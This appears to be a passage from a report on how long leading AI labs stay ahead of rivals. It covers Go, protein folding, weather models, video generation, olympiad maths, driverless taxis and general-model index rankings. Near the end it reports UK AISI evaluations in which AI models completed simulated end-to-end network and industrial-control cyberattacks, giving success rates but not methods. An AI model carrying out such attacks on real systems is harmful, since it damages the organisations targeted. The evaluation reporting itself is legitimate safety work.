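| Matrix multiplication, 5 by 5 | 2022 | days |
| Weather forecasting | 2022 | none, since Huawei published first |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2024 | about 4 months |

DeepMind's leads average about a year, and only those in Go and Stratego exceed two years. Someone who had heard of only those two would estimate its typical lead at about two and a half years.

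The list is rough. A rival that came close to AlphaFold 2 had not fully matched it. Each lead is measured from when DeepMind made the result public, so its true leads were somewhat longer. More seriously, the list includes only results that DeepMind chose to publish. Including projects that it tried and dropped would lower the average lead.

OpenAI's Dota 2 project left a fuller record of its failures. In August 2017 its bot beat several leading professionals at a simplified one-against-one version of the game. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), visitors to an event that month then played the bot more than 1,000 times and found three kinds of trick that reliably beat it. One was to lure dozens of the game's minor creatures into chasing the player around the map until the bot's tower fell.

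In June 2018 OpenAI announced it would try to beat a team of top professionals that August at the full five-a-side game of Dota 2, with a limited choice of characters. Its system, OpenAI Five, won two of three games against strong former professionals and commentators in early August. At the championship in Vancouver later that month, it lost both its matches, one to a Brazilian team in 52 minutes and one to five Chinese veterans in 45 minutes.

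OpenAI Five lost to professional Dota 2 players in August 2018 and beat the world champions eight months later, and people remember the win. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that OpenAI Five and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had both lost earlier live matches against professionals after winning in private. Those losses were to people, so they reveal little about either company's lead over other programs. But if OpenAI had stopped in August 2018, hardly anyone would now cite Dota 2 in an argument about AI progress.

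### Famous leads and typical leads

Choice of case can distort the picture a great deal even when every reported lead is real. Suppose that time leads follow an exponential distribution with an average of 12 months, and that people notice only those longer than 24 months. The share they notice is

e<sup>−24/12</sup> = e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 13.5%.

If the lengths of leads follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months, a lead that has already lasted 24 months will last another 12 on average. If people notice only leads that last at least 24 months, the leads they notice will average 36 months, three times the true average.

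If the true average lead were six months instead of 12, the famous leads would still average 30 months, not much less than 36. But people would notice only about 18 long leads in 1,000 contests, instead of 135. The share of contests that produce a famous lead is therefore much better evidence of the typical lead than how long the famous ones last, but observers usually don't know that share.

Fat tails make the distortion worse. If leads follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of six months, the true average is again 12 months. About 6% of leads exceed 24 months, and those average 48 months.

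In protein structure prediction, academics made an advance in 2016 as large as DeepMind's in 2018, but AlQuraishi noted in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that it had generated "few if any headlines". The earlier advance was arguably harder, because the academics started from a lower score. AlQuraishi was sure that an academic group with DeepMind's result would not have received the same coverage, and he credited DeepMind's publicity machine. If he is right, fame depends on who made an advance as well as on its size. People then remember large advances by well-known companies and forget similar ones by universities, which makes it look as if only companies achieve big jumps.

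AI Impacts knew that its survey of technology trends had this problem. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of abrupt change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash reward, and searching Google for images of graphs with sudden jumps. They left about 50 of the suggestions uninvestigated or unfinished. They warned that this process probably left their cases "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. Even so, nearly half of the trends contained no jump of more than ten years of progress. People who argue from the AI successes they remember select their cases in a similar way, but don't record how.

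### When the same lab keeps winning

People forget small leads, which can explain why the leads we hear about are large, but not why so many of them are DeepMind's. This is the best reply to the selection argument, and Hanson allowed for it when he wrote, before AlphaFold had entered a contest, that two big advances in a row would count for more than one.

Hanson may have had AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold in mind, but we can say two advances came "in a row" only if we know the whole sequence of results. Many teams published AI results between October 2017 and AlphaFold's much larger win in November 2020, and most of those results were small steps. Two large advances would be remarkable if they were the only results, but Hanson may have expected two among several hundred.

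The technology trends offer weak evidence about whether jumps repeat. AI Impacts found that 16 of its 38 trends, or 42%, had at least one jump that clearly broke from the earlier pattern. Only four of those 16, or 25%, had a second, so one jump didn't make another more likely in this collection. The researchers chose trends partly because they had heard of a jump in them, which inflates the 42%. They had much less reason to expect a second jump, so the 25% is probably closer to an unbiased rate. These figures describe technologies rather than teams, and a team can carry its skill from one problem to the next.

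Suppose that five equally good laboratories enter each of four contests. The chance that a laboratory we named in advance wins all four is (1/5)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 625. If we didn't name one in advance, the relevant chance is that any one of the five wins all four, which is 1 in 125. Either way, four straight wins would be good evidence that the laboratories weren't equal.

The figure changes greatly if the four contests are the ones we remember from a longer list. If the same five laboratories had entered 20 contests, each would have won four on average, and any given laboratory would have had about a 59% chance of winning at least four. A writer who described only those four wins would make a laboratory that was no better than the others appear to have won every contest.

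It also matters whether the rivals were serious. The table compares the chances of winning all four of four contests. The winning rates in its last two rows are invented.

| Assumption about the winner | Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning all four |
|---|---|---|
| One of five equal laboratories | 20% | 0.16% |
| Far better than four serious rivals | 60% | 13% |
| Ordinary, but the only serious entrant | 80% | 41% |

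A laboratory that won four contests was almost certainly not an ordinary one in a crowded field. It may have been brilliant, or it may have had almost no serious competitors. On these numbers, four wins are about three times as likely if it had almost no competitors, so an observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should conclude that this was probably the reason it won.

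DeepMind's four best-known wins are AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, and the protein contests of 2018 and 2020. DeepMind was almost the only serious entrant with AlphaGo, and perhaps also with AlphaGo Zero and in the 2018 protein contest.

The 2020 protein contest fits this description worst, because the competition had grown stronger by then. Picking cases in hindsight can't explain it either, because anyone watching in 2018 could have named the next CASP as the test of whether DeepMind's success would last. AlQuraishi wrote at the time that people were perhaps too optimistic, since DeepMind could enter the field for the first time only once and its excellent engineering might not bring the same gain again. In 2020, DeepMind won by a much wider margin than in 2018.

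Winning that contest would not be very surprising by itself, since each of five equal teams would have a 20% chance. The evidence for skill is the size of the margin, which equaled nearly five years of the field's ordinary progress. Choice of contest still played some part, because DeepMind decided to stay for 2020 and then did not enter in 2022, so its winning streak could not end that year.

Selection and weak competition therefore explain most of DeepMind's four wins, though one probably also required unusual ability. Counting all four as equal evidence of skill gives too much weight to the three against weaker opposition.

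### Recording attempts before the results

Better data could separate selection from skill. Medical journals faced a similar problem because researchers tended to publish the drug trials that worked. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. An AI lab could likewise register each project before starting it, listing the task, the measure of success, the start date, the staff and computing power, the known rivals and its own estimate of its chances. Someone would later add the result and how long another team took to match it.

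A list of all registered attempts would remove most of the bias in which cases we see. If the lengths of leads follow an exponential distribution, and a share *s* of all registered attempts led by more than 24 months, the average lead is 24 / ln(1/*s*) months. Five such leads in 40 attempts would mean an average of about 12 months, and 20 in 40 would mean about 35. Today we might know how many long leads there were, but not how many attempts.

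Parts of such a record exist. OpenAI published its Dota 2 goal two months before the 2018 championship. The announcement included a date, the restrictions on play and the words "We may not succeed", but no odds or list of rivals. CASP provides a better record because it keeps poor results, including that of AlQuraishi's own program in 2018.

Registering attempts would not remove the effect of choosing contests, because a lab could register only problems that suited it. To correct for this, the lab would also have to list the problems it considered and turned down, and record who later solved them and by how large a lead. In a stricter test, outsiders would pick a few problems at random from a list that several labs had agreed on. If one lab led by as much on those problems as on the ones it chose itself, its choice of contests could not explain its lead.

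## How quickly did rivals catch up where they had a reason to compete?

Go and protein structure prediction offered little profit, so they are poor tests of how long a lead lasts when rivals have a lot to gain. Weather forecasting, image and video generation, olympiad mathematics and driverless taxis are better tests, because large companies had reasons to enter all four.

The entry model from earlier in the report suggests that how quickly rivals catch up depends on the cost of entry as well as the size of the prize. In that model, a prize of $230 million supported 21 teams. Each paid $10 million to enter, or $210 million in all, and together they could expect to spend the other $20 million on running costs. If entry cost each team $105 million instead, the same prize would support two teams, and the average lead would grow from six months to ten years.

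### Weather forecasting

National weather services make forecasts by solving equations for the atmosphere on supercomputers, while machine-learning models learn from past weather. DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago, then feeds its predictions back in. It produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps and less than a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the most accurate conventional single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures.

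Huawei claimed in November 2022 that its model was more accurate than conventional weather forecasting, a month before DeepMind did the same. Others were close. *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023) cites FourCastNet, which Nvidia led, and a model by a single researcher, Ryan Keisler, both from February 2022. It also cites FuXi, a Chinese model from June 2023 that forecasts 15 days ahead.

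Rivals could enter the field cheaply mainly because the data were free. These models learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces the one they used and gives it away, so newcomers started with decades of measurements that governments had paid for. DeepMind also released GraphCast's code, and *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes adapting the model to Canada's own weather data. By then the European centre had built its own machine-learning model.

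Weather forecasts are worth a great deal to airlines and energy traders, but public services give most of them away, which limits what a private firm can charge. Several firms entered anyway, because entry cost little and scientific prestige was reason enough.

### Image and video generation

OpenAI took an early lead in image generation in April 2022, when it showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Google published a rival, Imagen, in May and reported that people preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's in side-by-side comparisons, but didn't release the system. The start-up Midjourney opened its service to the public in July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download. OpenAI's lead was one month counting Google's paper, or about three months counting only products people could use.

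All of these systems used diffusion, a published technique in which a network learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Stable Diffusion was trained on a public catalogue of images and captions from the web. The main expense was computing power, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

OpenAI demonstrated its video generator, Sora, in February 2024. Sora could make clips up to a minute long, but OpenAI gave access to only a few users until December. The Chinese company Kuaishou opened its own video generator, Kling, to users in June, four months after OpenAI's demonstration and six months before Sora's wider release.

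Sora's later history shows that a company can stop competing in a market without having been beaten there. OpenAI released a Sora app in September 2025. *Sora-ry, Not Sorry* (iDrop News, 2026) reports that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power, and that OpenAI wanted to put its chips and money into business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. OpenAI told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics.

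The prize in the entry model therefore has to be compared with what a company could earn by using its chips elsewhere. A strong competitor may leave a market worth billions if another use of the same chips would earn more. Any lead that Google or ByteDance now holds over OpenAI in video partly reflects OpenAI's decision to use its chips for other work, so it is weak evidence that either company is better at making video models.

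### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. AI companies earn almost nothing from the contest itself, but a good result brings publicity and is a sign of skill at long chains of reasoning, which they can sell.

Google's systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score, but took two to three days, according to an Agence France-Presse report in HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026). Students get nine hours. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). OpenAI announced its score two days before Google did, and the start-up Harmonic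 claimed a gold-level result later that month.

Google's lead at silver level therefore lasted at most a year. It may have been much shorter, because a company that matched Google's score in the winter would have had no new olympiad in which to prove it. CASP has the same problem because it is held only every two years.

OpenAI caught up using a different method from AlphaProof, Google's main system in 2024. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, after people had translated the problems into it. A year later, OpenAI and Google both used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limit.

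In 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42 at the olympiad. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, was entering for the first time. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had also scored 42. But Jurnalul notes that the organisers marked only Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the other four.

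It is hard to tell from six perfect scores which system leads, because the olympiad can no longer measure the margin between the best systems. If one system has a 99% chance of solving each problem and another has a 95% chance, the weaker one fails five times as often. But over six problems, their chances of a perfect score are 94% and 74%, and they would both get one about 69% of the time.

### Copying a method and finding one

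In weather, images, video and mathematics, a rival matched the first strong result within a year, and usually much sooner. Whether this means the first team had no special ability depends on what the rivals knew.

If a rival could find the method alone at rate *f* per year, and could copy it at rate *k* per year once the winner has published, the average wait after publication is 1/(*f* + *k*) years. With *k* = 2, copying alone would take six months on average. The table compares a case where the winner was exceptional and a rival would have needed ten years to find the method with a case where a rival would have needed one year.

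| | Winner exceptional (*f* = 0.1) | Winner ordinary (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival can copy: chance of a match within six months | 65% | 78% |
| Rival can't copy: chance of a match within six months | 5% | 39% |

If the winner has published its method, a rival's match within six months is only 1.2 times as likely when the winner had ordinary skill at discovery as when it had exceptional skill. A match should therefore hardly change an observer's view of the winner's skill. If the method is still secret, the same match is eight times as likely when the winner's skill was ordinary, so it is strong evidence of ordinary skill.

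The quick copies of AlphaGo Zero after 2017 belong in the first row. RoseTTAFold, which followed AlphaFold 2 within seven months, falls between the rows because David Baker's group had only an outline of AlphaFold 2's method.

The newer cases are more informative because copying explains less of how rivals caught up. GraphCast appeared a month after Huawei's paper, too soon for DeepMind to have built it from that paper. The gold-level results in 2025 were announced two days apart. When Kling came out, OpenAI had released few details of Sora's design. In each case at least two companies could find a working method, so an exceptional talent for discovery does not explain well why one of them came first.

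The rival teams shared a starting point. Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (2022) cites both February models, and every video lab could read the same research on diffusion. When a field publishes most of its advances, several teams can make the next one at about the same time, even if some are more skilled than others. These cases are therefore evidence about fields with open research. A company that kept several advances to itself might hold its lead for longer.

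### Waymo and the rivals that left

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that the prospect of profit shortens leads. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to a fleet of more than 3,600 cars. The potential market is large. Morgan Stanley has estimated that China alone could have a million driverless taxis by 2035, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

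Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did the same in San Francisco in February 2022, and Baidu began charging for driverless rides in two Chinese cities that August. By this measure, Waymo's lead was only 16 months.

Waymo's lead was much longer in driving experience and safety record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million each quarter. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to company data in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla, which began driverless rides in January 2026, had covered 3.1 million miles by October 18, a total Waymo had passed in 2023. By mileage, Waymo was about three years ahead and had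 driven more than 85 times as far.

Four things could account for Waymo's position: better technology, permits, capital, or the departure of its competitors.

**Cruise.** In August 2023 California's regulators let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service after spending more than $10 billion on it.

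Cruise had both permits and money in August 2023, so a lack of either can't explain why it fell behind. General Motors decided that finishing would take too much more time and money, as other companies had before it. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. When rivals quit, a lead lasts longer even if the leader does nothing differently. In the simple racing model, if the winner has five rivals that each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year, its lead lasts two years on average. If three of them quit, the average lead becomes five years.

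But Cruise left partly because of a safety failure, and Waymo carried passengers in the same city without a comparable one. Cruise's withdrawal therefore can't be fully separated from its capability, because a company whose cars drive more safely is less likely to have to stop.

The technology seems to have held back rivals in driverless taxis more than permits did. If permits had been the main obstacle, rivals should have caught up earliest where rules were loosest. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars, yet no company had a lasting driverless taxi service there by the end of 2023.

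Tesla's registered fleet in Texas has since grown from 42 vehicles in late May 2026 to 1,302 on November 10, when Waymo had 1,297, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Registered cars may not all be carrying passengers, though. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had only about 500 cars in service in Texas in September.

Tesla's driverless mileage doubled about once a month, from 380,000 in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to 3.1 million in October. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether that included miles with a supervisor on board. It probably included some, because the company's own counter was rising by roughly half a million driverless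 miles a week in late October, and reaching 10 million by early December would have taken more than twice that pace.

Building a safety record takes longer than building a fleet. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports Tesla's own estimate that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the 3.1 million miles. Tesla's cars caused none of either. If collisions happen at random, a driver only as safe as a human would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of covering those miles without an injury crash, but a 59% chance of not hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The lack of pedestrian and cyclist collisions is therefore almost no evidence that Tesla's cars are better than human drivers at avoiding them.

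Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist for the chance of getting such a clean record by luck to be 5% or less. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than six years. A thousand cars would need four months. A company with more money can therefore build a safety record faster by running more cars, but only if its cars are safe enough for regulators to allow a thousand of them on the road.

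Tesla's count of zero injuries is also open to dispute, because it includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) uses federal crash reports to argue in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's crashes have risen faster than its mileage.

Rules do affect competition in California. Tesla's Bay Area taxis still need a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), while Waymo runs without one in the same cities. But the state also banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, as Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports. Companies earn permits by driving safely and can lose them, so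 permits are partly a measure of capability.

The Chinese company Pony.ai gives some idea of what Waymo's rivals might have done if they had stayed in the industry. When investors pulled out in 2022, its chief executive told staff that the first goal was to survive. Its robotaxi revenue fell from $9 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, and driverless trucks brought in most of the money that kept it going, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). The same article reports that WeRide, a Chinese rival, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July 2026.

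By the end of September Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis, about three quarters of Bloomberg's estimate for Waymo. Its operating loss for the quarter was $68.7 million, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). At that rate it would take more than 36 years to lose the $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. Pony.ai keeps its costs down by having partners own many of the cars. Baidu's Apollo Go drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). That is around two fifths of Waymo's quarterly distance, though Baidu's figure may include test drives with a person on board.

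Waymo has a large lead over other American companies, but its lead worldwide is much smaller. Chinese companies can't easily challenge it in the United States, because American rules issued in 2025 bar Chinese driving software from new cars, starting with 2027 models. Waymo doesn't operate in China. Nobody has compared their cars on the same streets, and published safety figures are hard to compare because traffic and reporting differ. London may offer the first good comparison, since Baidu is testing there and Pony.ai and Waymo both plan to enter.

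Waymo's lead seems to have several causes. Permits divide the world market, but they don't explain why Waymo outlasted its American rivals, several of which had enough capital to compete. Waymo's lead lasted longer because those rivals withdrew. Its technology was also better than Cruise's in the respects that mattered, but how much better it is than Pony.ai's or Baidu's is unknown.

### The cases side by side

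The table adds Go and protein structure, and lists images and video separately because their first results were two years apart. Each lead is the time from the first strong public result to a rival's first comparable one.

| Area | Reward | Main barrier | First strong result | First comparable rival | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Prestige, some revenue | Low, since the data were free | Huawei, November 2022 | DeepMind, December 2022 | 1 month |
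| Images | Large consumer market | Computing power | OpenAI, April 2022 | Google, May 2022 | 1 month |
| Video | Large consumer market | More computing power | OpenAI, February 2024 | Kuaishou, June 2024 | 4 months |
| Olympiad mathematics, silver level | Prestige | Researchers and computing power | Google, July 2024 | OpenAI, July 2025 | At most a year |
| Driverless taxis | Very large market | Safety record, fleet, permits | Waymo, October 2020 | Cruise, February 2022 | 16 months to launch, about 3 years in Tesla's mileage |
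| Go | Prestige | Staff, and little reason to try | DeepMind, March 2016 | Facebook, May 2018 | 26 months |
| Protein structure, 2020 | Scientific value, little revenue | A large, coordinated team | DeepMind, November 2020 | Baker's group, June 2021 | Under 7 months |

Potential revenue alone doesn't explain how long leads lasted, since weather forecasting offered less revenue than taxis and had a far shorter lead. The cost of entry explains more. Rivals matched the leader within four months wherever they could start with public data or published methods and had enough chips. Go is the exception, because entry was cheap and the lead still lasted over two years. Rivals stay out when entry costs too much for the reward, either because the cost is high, as with taxis, or because the reward is small, as with Go. The same was partly true of protein structure, where drug companies saw too little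 profit to invest.

This pattern is still weak evidence. Suppose three of the six areas had long leads, and some irrelevant feature also applied to three areas at random. That feature would match the long leads perfectly 1 time in 20. Someone who tried five features, such as data, computing power, permits, safety record and physical fleet, would find at least one perfect match about 23% of the time even if none of them mattered. The six areas are also famous, so they are a selected sample.

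It is also easy to name a barrier after seeing a long lead. A fairer test would estimate how hard a field is to enter before anyone knows who is ahead. This is possible for the safety record a driverless taxi company needs, because the human collision rate and the company's planned fleet are enough to work out how many months of driving it will take.

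## How close are rivals among general-purpose AI models?

Since 2024, a rival has typically matched the best general-purpose AI model within about three months. Like driverless taxis, these models have a very large market and cost a great deal to build. If those two features decided how long leads last, one company might have stayed years ahead.

### One scale for many tests

Measuring that lead requires a common scale. Companies test their models on different benchmarks, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. No single test can compare the models of 2023 with those of 2026, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests.

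The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on the benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and about 35 more on the one with a slope of 0.08.

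Epoch uses all the scores it has collected to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope together. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo, the scale has no maximum and only differences between scores are meaningful.

### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes in the lead, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

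These figures count models, so they exaggerate how often one company overtook another. In Epoch AI's scores, eight of the 17 changes in first place up to June 2026 were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of that time, and Anthropic and Google shared the rest. Five of OpenAI's 12 record models were "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above the ordinary GPT-5.5 released the same day, so some of OpenAI's time in first place came from offering a more expensive version.

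The table gives the time lead over other companies for GPT-4 and for each model that took first place from another company, up to the end of 2025.

| Model | Company | Released | ECI | First rival to match it | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus | 50 weeks |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 weeks |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 weeks |
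| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini | 12 weeks |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.6 | o3 | 2 weeks |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 weeks |

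Some of these leads depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks. If that counts as a match, o3's lead falls from 31 weeks to 12.

Including record models that replaced one from the same company, there were 16 leads between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, with an average of 88 days and a median of 90. In the simple racing model, an average lead of three months means that the leader's rivals together succeed about four times a year. That model also predicts a median of about 61 days. The actual leads are more regular, as they would be if progress took many small steps rather than one lucky insight. This evidence is weak, though, because the leads overlap, and Gemini 3 Pro alone ended four of them.

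OpenAI's record looks like that of a team that is somewhat stronger than its rivals, or one that releases models more often. It came first repeatedly, but never again by as much as it had with GPT-4.

### Turning index points into months

The top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate was about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from 8 before. Dividing a model's lead in points by the annual rate gives the lead in years.

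OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two points are worth

2 / 15 × 12 ≈ 1.6 months, or 2 / 14 × 12 ≈ 1.7 months.

Index points can also be converted into the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which the research organisation METR measures. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of that length when it launched the index. If this still holds, a model with a two-point lead can complete tasks about a third longer.

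Converting points to months gives only a rough estimate, because it uses the frontier's rate of improvement, while the time needed to catch up depends on the follower's. In July 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4. At the frontier's rate of 8 points a year, Anthropic would have needed ten months to catch up, but it took under eight.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. Three other models released by the end of July, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored within 1.5 points of it. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, because the errors in their scores can be correlated. Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that compares two models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a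 Bayesian model*).

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate index with a similar result. In September, the index put Astra and Fable 5.1 level (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

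GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62. OpenAI made that gain in less than 11 weeks, so Anthropic's lead of about three points amounted to roughly six weeks of progress at that pace.

### Gaps that an average hides

Because averaging shrinks gaps, models with similar overall scores on the index can differ widely on single abilities. In Lee's breakdown of the September scores, Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra was about seven weeks ahead overall but, if points are converted to time at the same rate, two or three months behind in software engineering.

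The differences on single benchmarks can be larger still. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores from the launch of Fable 5.2 in November:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated two-armed robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
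| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% on the robot test, so Anthropic more than doubled its score in about two months. A lead on one such test may not extend to robotics in general. On Artificial Analysis's own robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75.

Companies also choose which comparisons to publish. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a legal benchmark at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate, for about a sixth of the cost. OpenAI chose that benchmark, and the two models are only three points apart on a general index.

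Models with equal scores may also differ greatly in price. When GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on the index in September, it cost about 40% as much per task, so a customer with a fixed budget could have got much more work out of it.

### Breaking into a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts.

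For less than a month, Anthropic's Mythos was the only model known to have finished the attack. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos' three successes to GPT-5.5's two are no evidence that Mythos was better, because five successes can't be divided more evenly between two models.

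Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's separate set of expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The two companies made nearly the same large jump within weeks of each other. OpenAI had too little time to build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos, so exceptional talent for discovery at Anthropic doesn't explain the jump well.

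A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that Mythos is better.

The same checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. It is unclear how soon a rival matched that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later claimed a perfect score for the model of that name on a different cyber test, ExploitBench, but the two tests can't be compared.

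### Astra and the Erdős problems

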